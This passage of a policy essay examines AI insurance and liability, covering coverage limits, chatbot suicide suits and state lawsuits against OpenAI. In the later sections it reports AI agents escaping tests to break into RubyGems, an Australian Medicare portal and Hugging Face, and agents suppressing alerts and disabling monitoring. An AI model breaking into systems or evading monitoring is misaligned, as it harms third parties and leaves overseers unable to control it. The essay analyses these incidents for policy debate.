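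A few specialists now sell explicit AI cover. Armilla AI offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires its customers to pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter, so the premium-and-inspection mechanism exists on a small scale. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

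Frontier developers can buy only a little more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier developers. Anthropic warned in its filing for its stock market launch in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

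The table compares these sums with the epidemic. The last column shows how much each amount of insurance would add to the yearly value of the biology filter if premiums tracked the risk exactly.

| Cover | Amount | Share of $5 trillion | Added value of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist policy | $50 million | 0.001% | $25,000 |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.006% | $150,000 |
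| Both funded nuclear layers | $15.5 billion | 0.3% | $7.75 million |
| All capital of US property and casualty insurers | About $1 trillion | 20% | $500 million |

Under strict liability, the filter is already worth $250 million a year to a developer with $500 billion, so requiring $300 million of insurance would make almost no difference. The requirement could help with the $300 million break-in, but only if the developer could not otherwise pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance therefore matters most for small developers with dangerous models, much as the Texas bonds mattered most for small drillers.

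Insurers are holding back for reasons that more demand alone won't overcome. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford one mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers also know little about the models. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of its hacking skills, and the broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

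Abraham is more optimistic about the market for AI cover than about insurers as regulators. In May 2026 he and the law professor Catherine Sharkey wrote that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a specialized market to develop, as one did for cyber risks over about 20 years.

### Allen's four measures

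Allen, formerly of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to speed this up. His main aim is to help American businesses adopt AI, so whether his measures would also deter catastrophic risk is a separate question.

He would start with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, as pilots do, but would have to report severe ones. The data would help insurers charge careless developers more. Insurers would learn less about catastrophes, unless the reports included near misses and they could work out which might have been much worse.

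Allen would also bring federal and state officials together to narrow the broadest exclusions, identify what businesses cannot insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London did something similar for cyber risks from 2019. If policies no longer covered AI without mentioning it, premiums could reflect the risk, though some customers might lose their protection.

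He would then prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, with developers and the industry paying first. He cites the AIUC report's outline, in which private insurance covers about $500 million and an industry pool covers an amount in the low tens of billions. Those sums would make a developer worth $6 billion more careful. For a leading developer, the effect would depend on whether it still owed any losses above those sums. If public money covered them instead, the backstop would weaken deterrence.

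Allen warns that the nuclear insurance model does not fit AI neatly, because a few companies run about a hundred reactors in known places, while thousands of businesses use the same AI model. This is a stronger objection to insuring those businesses than to insuring the few companies that train frontier models. A dispute over what counts as a covered catastrophe could also delay payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, because the policies excluded acts of war.

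His last measure is to license independent organizations to verify AI systems against agreed standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for his paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers and would shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Under both rules, verifiers would still want repeat business from developers.

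Under Ohio's bill, a court would presume that a verified developer was not liable for the harm its verification covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence of deliberate misconduct or concealment. A developer with that protection would have little reason to take precautions beyond those the verifier required.

### What Congress has proposed

No federal AI liability bill is known to require a developer to carry insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that regulates safety rather than liability, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, but Weil writes that linking those checks to insurance would take an amendment. Congress would then have to decide how much cover to require. Insurers can now meet a requirement in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but one large enough to affect the leading developers could stop them from operating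 until a market for that much cover existed.

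## How AI companies have responded to lawsuits and incidents

Frontier developers can insure only a small part of what they might owe, so a large judgment would cost their owners directly. Families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024, and OpenAI has faced lawsuits over its escaped agents since September 2026. The companies' behavior before and after these suits is the most direct evidence of whether liability makes AI developers more careful.

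### Suits over harm to users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Google had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive practices. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before a jury had decided whether the app was defective.

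Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. They bring claims for strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused the product.

More suits followed, and on December 1, 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families do not yet know whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, filed three negligence suits in October.

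If OpenAI lost all 33 cases and had to pay $5 million in each, the figure used for the teenager in the earlier test case, it would owe $165 million, or about 0.02% of its March valuation of $852 billion. Punitive damages or thousands of further claims could make the total much larger, but compensation in the known cases would hardly affect the company's finances.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings. The ten counts include negligence, product liability and fraud, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A personal claim like the one against Altman continues after an executive leaves the company,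 so it might influence managers who expect to leave before a disaster. Eight more states sued on October 14, using the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

Character.AI went bankrupt that month. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions both the suits over minors' deaths and the company's trouble earning revenue, so the suits may not have been the main cause. Whatever the cause, anyone with a new claim against the company now has to compete with its other creditors or try to collect from Google.

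### What the two companies changed

| Date | Change | Recent pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a suicide hotline pop-up, a reminder after an hour of use and tighter filters for minors | Garcia sues the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families sued days earlier |
| August 2025 | OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls | The Raines sue the same day |
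| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry; the Senate holds a hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | The same inquiry, a new California statute and the GUARD Act's introduction |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages and restricting accounts that seem to belong to minors | Seven more suits in November |
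| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT | More suits over the same model |

The dates are consistent with lawsuits having made the companies act, but also with other explanations. Character.AI must have started building its new features before the day Garcia sued. It may have expected a suit, since her son had died eight months earlier, or it may have decided on its own that the app needed them. When it announced the end of open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o because few people still chose it.

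Other episodes suggest that publicity can be enough to make AI companies change their products. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, after a senator opened an investigation, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, within days of users' complaints and before any family had sued it over a death.

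Nobody can fully separate the effects of publicity from those of liability, because lawsuits create publicity. The complaints put the boys' conversations with the chatbots on the public record, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified at the Senate hearing. A suit can therefore change a company's behavior even if the company never expects to pay much. This would help with catastrophic risk only if a suit over some smaller failure came before a catastrophe.

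Character.AI's decision on minors is also the clearest case of a company giving up a risky activity, as the booking company in the opening example did under strict liability. But the company said minors were a small part of its audience, so it lost much less than a frontier developer would by withholding its best model.

### Whether this care extends to larger dangers

Most of the changes in the table would do nothing to stop an epidemic or a large cyberattack. An adult terrorist would pass an age check, and parental controls do not apply to an AI agent in a developer's own test.

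Of these changes, OpenAI's work on long conversations seems most likely to reduce catastrophic risk too. If a chatbot's safety training becomes less reliable over hundreds of messages, users may find it easier to get help with a biological virus as well as encouragement to self-harm. OpenAI also began sending some distressed users to its reasoning models, which it said follow safety rules more consistently and resist attempts to trick them. Using those models more widely could also help against terrorists. But OpenAI said the change was for people in distress, and it already had separate safeguards for biology.

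Anthropic tightened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for a new agent that July. Both acted under their own rules, and no victim of an AI-assisted biological attack had sued either company. The rules may partly reflect a fear of future liability, but the companies also had employees, customers and governments to satisfy.

The Raine complaint does address a release decision, alleging that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch it before a Google product. If juries punished rushed testing, developers would have reason to allow more time for all their tests, including those for dangerous skills. So far no jury has done so, and no frontier developer is known to have delayed a release because of a chatbot suit.

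The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that consumer suits do little to reduce other risks. When its agents escaped, OpenAI had been defending the Raine case for most of a year and had improved ChatGPT during that time. But a developer builds many of its safeguards into the product that customers use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes those safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. Improving how the public version handles teenagers does not make it safer to test a model without safeguards. The escapes might have been worse without the consumer suits, though it is hard to see how.

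### Three break-ins

In May 2026, someone flooded RubyGems, a library of free code for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts while it dealt with the attack. Four months later, three outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had very likely carried out the attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). As of September 15, OpenAI was investigating their report (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

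In June an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare statistics portal. The government did not find out until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Hugging Face attack in July lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

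| | Agents acted | Victim or public learned that OpenAI was responsible | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | September | Four months |
| Medicare portal | June | September | Three months |
| Hugging Face | July | July 21 | Less than two weeks |

OpenAI says it has changed its practices since then. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) lists technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. These changes concern testing and security, unlike parental controls, so they are directly relevant to catastrophic risk.

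OpenAI's responses began before anyone sued over the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation in August, and the first suit was filed on September 29. OpenAI may have been preparing for litigation, but it also had to reassure customers who were about to give its agents access to their own systems. Its engineers also had reason to fix the test network regardless of legal risk, because hundreds of agents had escaped from a test.

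It is also unclear how well the changes work. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### The suits over escaped agents

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the September suit. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a state statute, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

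The statute removes a defense, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers or caused the entry. It may also have to explain why it can sue, since the computers belonged to someone else. The statute's date matters more for deterrence, because OpenAI's agents broke into other systems several months after California had ruled out the autonomy defense. This one state rule was evidently not enough to prevent careless tests, although some developers might have been even less careful without it.

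In California's own suit, filed on November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the public, and that its safety promises were deceptive business practices. Neither claim depends on the computer crime law. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, then for several weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

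This theory avoids most of the problems that the shipping company would face under the AI LEAD Act. The state does not need to show a sale, a defective product or a financial loss. It also does not have to wait for a disaster, because a judge can order a company to end a nuisance that has done little damage so far.

The theory has limits. When California courts held paint companies liable for lead in old houses, they required proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. That may be why Bonta devoted so much of his complaint to what OpenAI knew. OpenAI could also argue that it has fixed the problem, so there is no longer a nuisance to end. Against that, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that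 every major AI lab has identified. That would be a poor defense in a negligence case, since the tugboat owner was held liable for not having a radio even though radios were not yet standard in the industry.

California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, but $25 billion if it counted one misleading promise to each of ten million Californian users. Judges have wide discretion and would be unlikely to impose anything near the higher figure. Still, the difference suggests that OpenAI risks larger penalties for what it told the public about its tests than for the tests themselves. A developer could reduce that risk by promising less, without making anyone safer.

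Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. His office had announced its investigation about two months before it sued (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI therefore faced a possible state case throughout the autumn, when it was publishing most of its accounts of earlier incidents.

### Whether fear of liability delayed disclosure

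The delays over RubyGems and Medicare fit Ramakrishnan's argument that liability discourages disclosure. So does the California complaint's use of OpenAI's statements, including its warnings, its admissions and a remark by current and former employees about the risk of losing control. Both suits also center on the Hugging Face incident, the one OpenAI disclosed fastest, so a rival developer might conclude that staying silent is safer.

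The strongest evidence for the argument concerns OpenAI's conduct after the investigation began. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it engaged constructively. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to tell the other side as little as possible, but withholding details from a prosecutor is different from failing to warn a victim.

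Willison suggests that OpenAI stayed silent about RubyGems either because it could not tell from its records that its agents were responsible, or because it knew and chose not to say so. If it could not tell, fear of liability could have delayed disclosure only by discouraging OpenAI from looking through its records, and poor monitoring would explain that just as well. OpenAI's account of Hugging Face supports poor monitoring, since the company says it did not detect even that much larger attack on its own.

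If OpenAI did know, it probably didn't stay silent to avoid paying damages. The attack disrupted a service for programmers and apparently caused little lasting harm, so a court would probably have awarded a small sum. Bad publicity and a government inquiry would have hurt OpenAI more, especially as it prepared to sell shares. The Next Web reported in June that OpenAI was expected to file for its stock listing within weeks. But the listing could also have given OpenAI a reason to disclose the attack, because securities law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks before it sells them shares.

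OpenAI may also have thought it had no duty to report the RubyGems incident. It told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about RubyGems, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. European Commission guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. The law also may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The duty to report the Hugging Face attack was clearer because that attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9.

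The European reports offer a rough test of the liability explanation. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for developers, under which reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If fear of admitting fault were the main obstacle, OpenAI should have been more willing to report RubyGems under the code. It did not report RubyGems there either, which suggests that it was unaware of the duty to report or unsure about it. The test isn't decisive, because a report could still prompt questions from other governments or leak to victims' lawyers.

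OpenAI disclosed more incidents after a lawsuit in September increased the threat of liability. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by October 16 the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. If fear of lawsuits had been the main reason for its earlier silence, the September lawsuit should have led it to disclose less. But federal pressure also increased, and Eastland reported that the administration's task force issued its October 9 warning after Anthropic disclosed a breach. The outside researchers had also shown that OpenAI could not count on keeping incidents secret.

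Three incidents at one company cannot settle the question. The most useful evidence would be the dates OpenAI's staff first suspected each break-in and what its lawyers then advised. The California suit may reveal those dates, but legal privilege will probably keep the advice confidential.

Better reporting rules would help with several of the possible causes. LawAI wants California to require developers to report events that anyone can recognize, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm results. It also proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they would gain nothing by failing to look. LawAI points out that a developer can now limit what the state learns about internal use by assessing it less thoroughly.

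### The Illinois liability shield

Companies that fear liability can take more care or ask for a law that protects them. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

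The shield would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would need to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests at release. It could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had already signed the EU code, so it might have had to do little more to qualify.

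The bill requires only "a high-level summary" of the developer's procedures in the protocol and sets no minimum standard for them, so a developer could stay protected by promising little and keeping those promises. Victims of the $5 trillion epidemic could recover nothing for ordinary carelessness, while the shipping company could still sue over its $300 million loss. The bill would remove liability for the largest harms, where developers already have too little incentive to take care, and leave it for smaller ones.

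The question would be harder if an escaped test agent caused a catastrophe, because its developer would not have released the model or published a release report. The developer might instead rely on the EU code, its federal agreement, or an exception for models that it does not expect to differ materially in risk from one it has already evaluated.

WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill is not known to have become law. It would have lapsed if Congress adopted overlapping requirements, which fits OpenAI's stated preference for one national standard over different rules in each state.

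OpenAI's support shows that it saw some benefit in the Illinois shield, but not that it greatly feared liability. Suppose 4% of the epidemic's victims, roughly Illinois's share of the US population, sued under Illinois law. If the shield blocked their claims, the developer would still owe $4.8 trillion to everyone else. A developer with $500 billion would lose everything either way, so the Illinois shield alone would save its owners nothing.

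The shield would be worth more in a disaster that the developer could survive. Suppose a $20 billion cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and victims would win a quarter of their valid claims. Excusing 4% of the damages would save the developer an average of $2 million a year, or $50 million if every state copied the bill. Supporting a bill costs very little by comparison, so a company might do it even if it thought a disaster extremely unlikely.

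A company might also want a liability shield because it expects juries to blame careful developers, or because its investors dislike uncertainty. Neither reason implies that liability was making the company more careful. A company can even lobby instead of taking precautions, since a developer that expects to get a shield has less reason to pay for precautions that would benefit it only in a future lawsuit.

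Anthropic's opposition makes it harder to generalize about what developers want. It faces much the same liability as OpenAI, but it may expect to do better in court than its rivals or value its reputation for safety more than the protection. In 2024, it asked California's legislature to narrow SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, to rely more on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes. That proposal would also have reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred, so it was not simply a request for more accountability.
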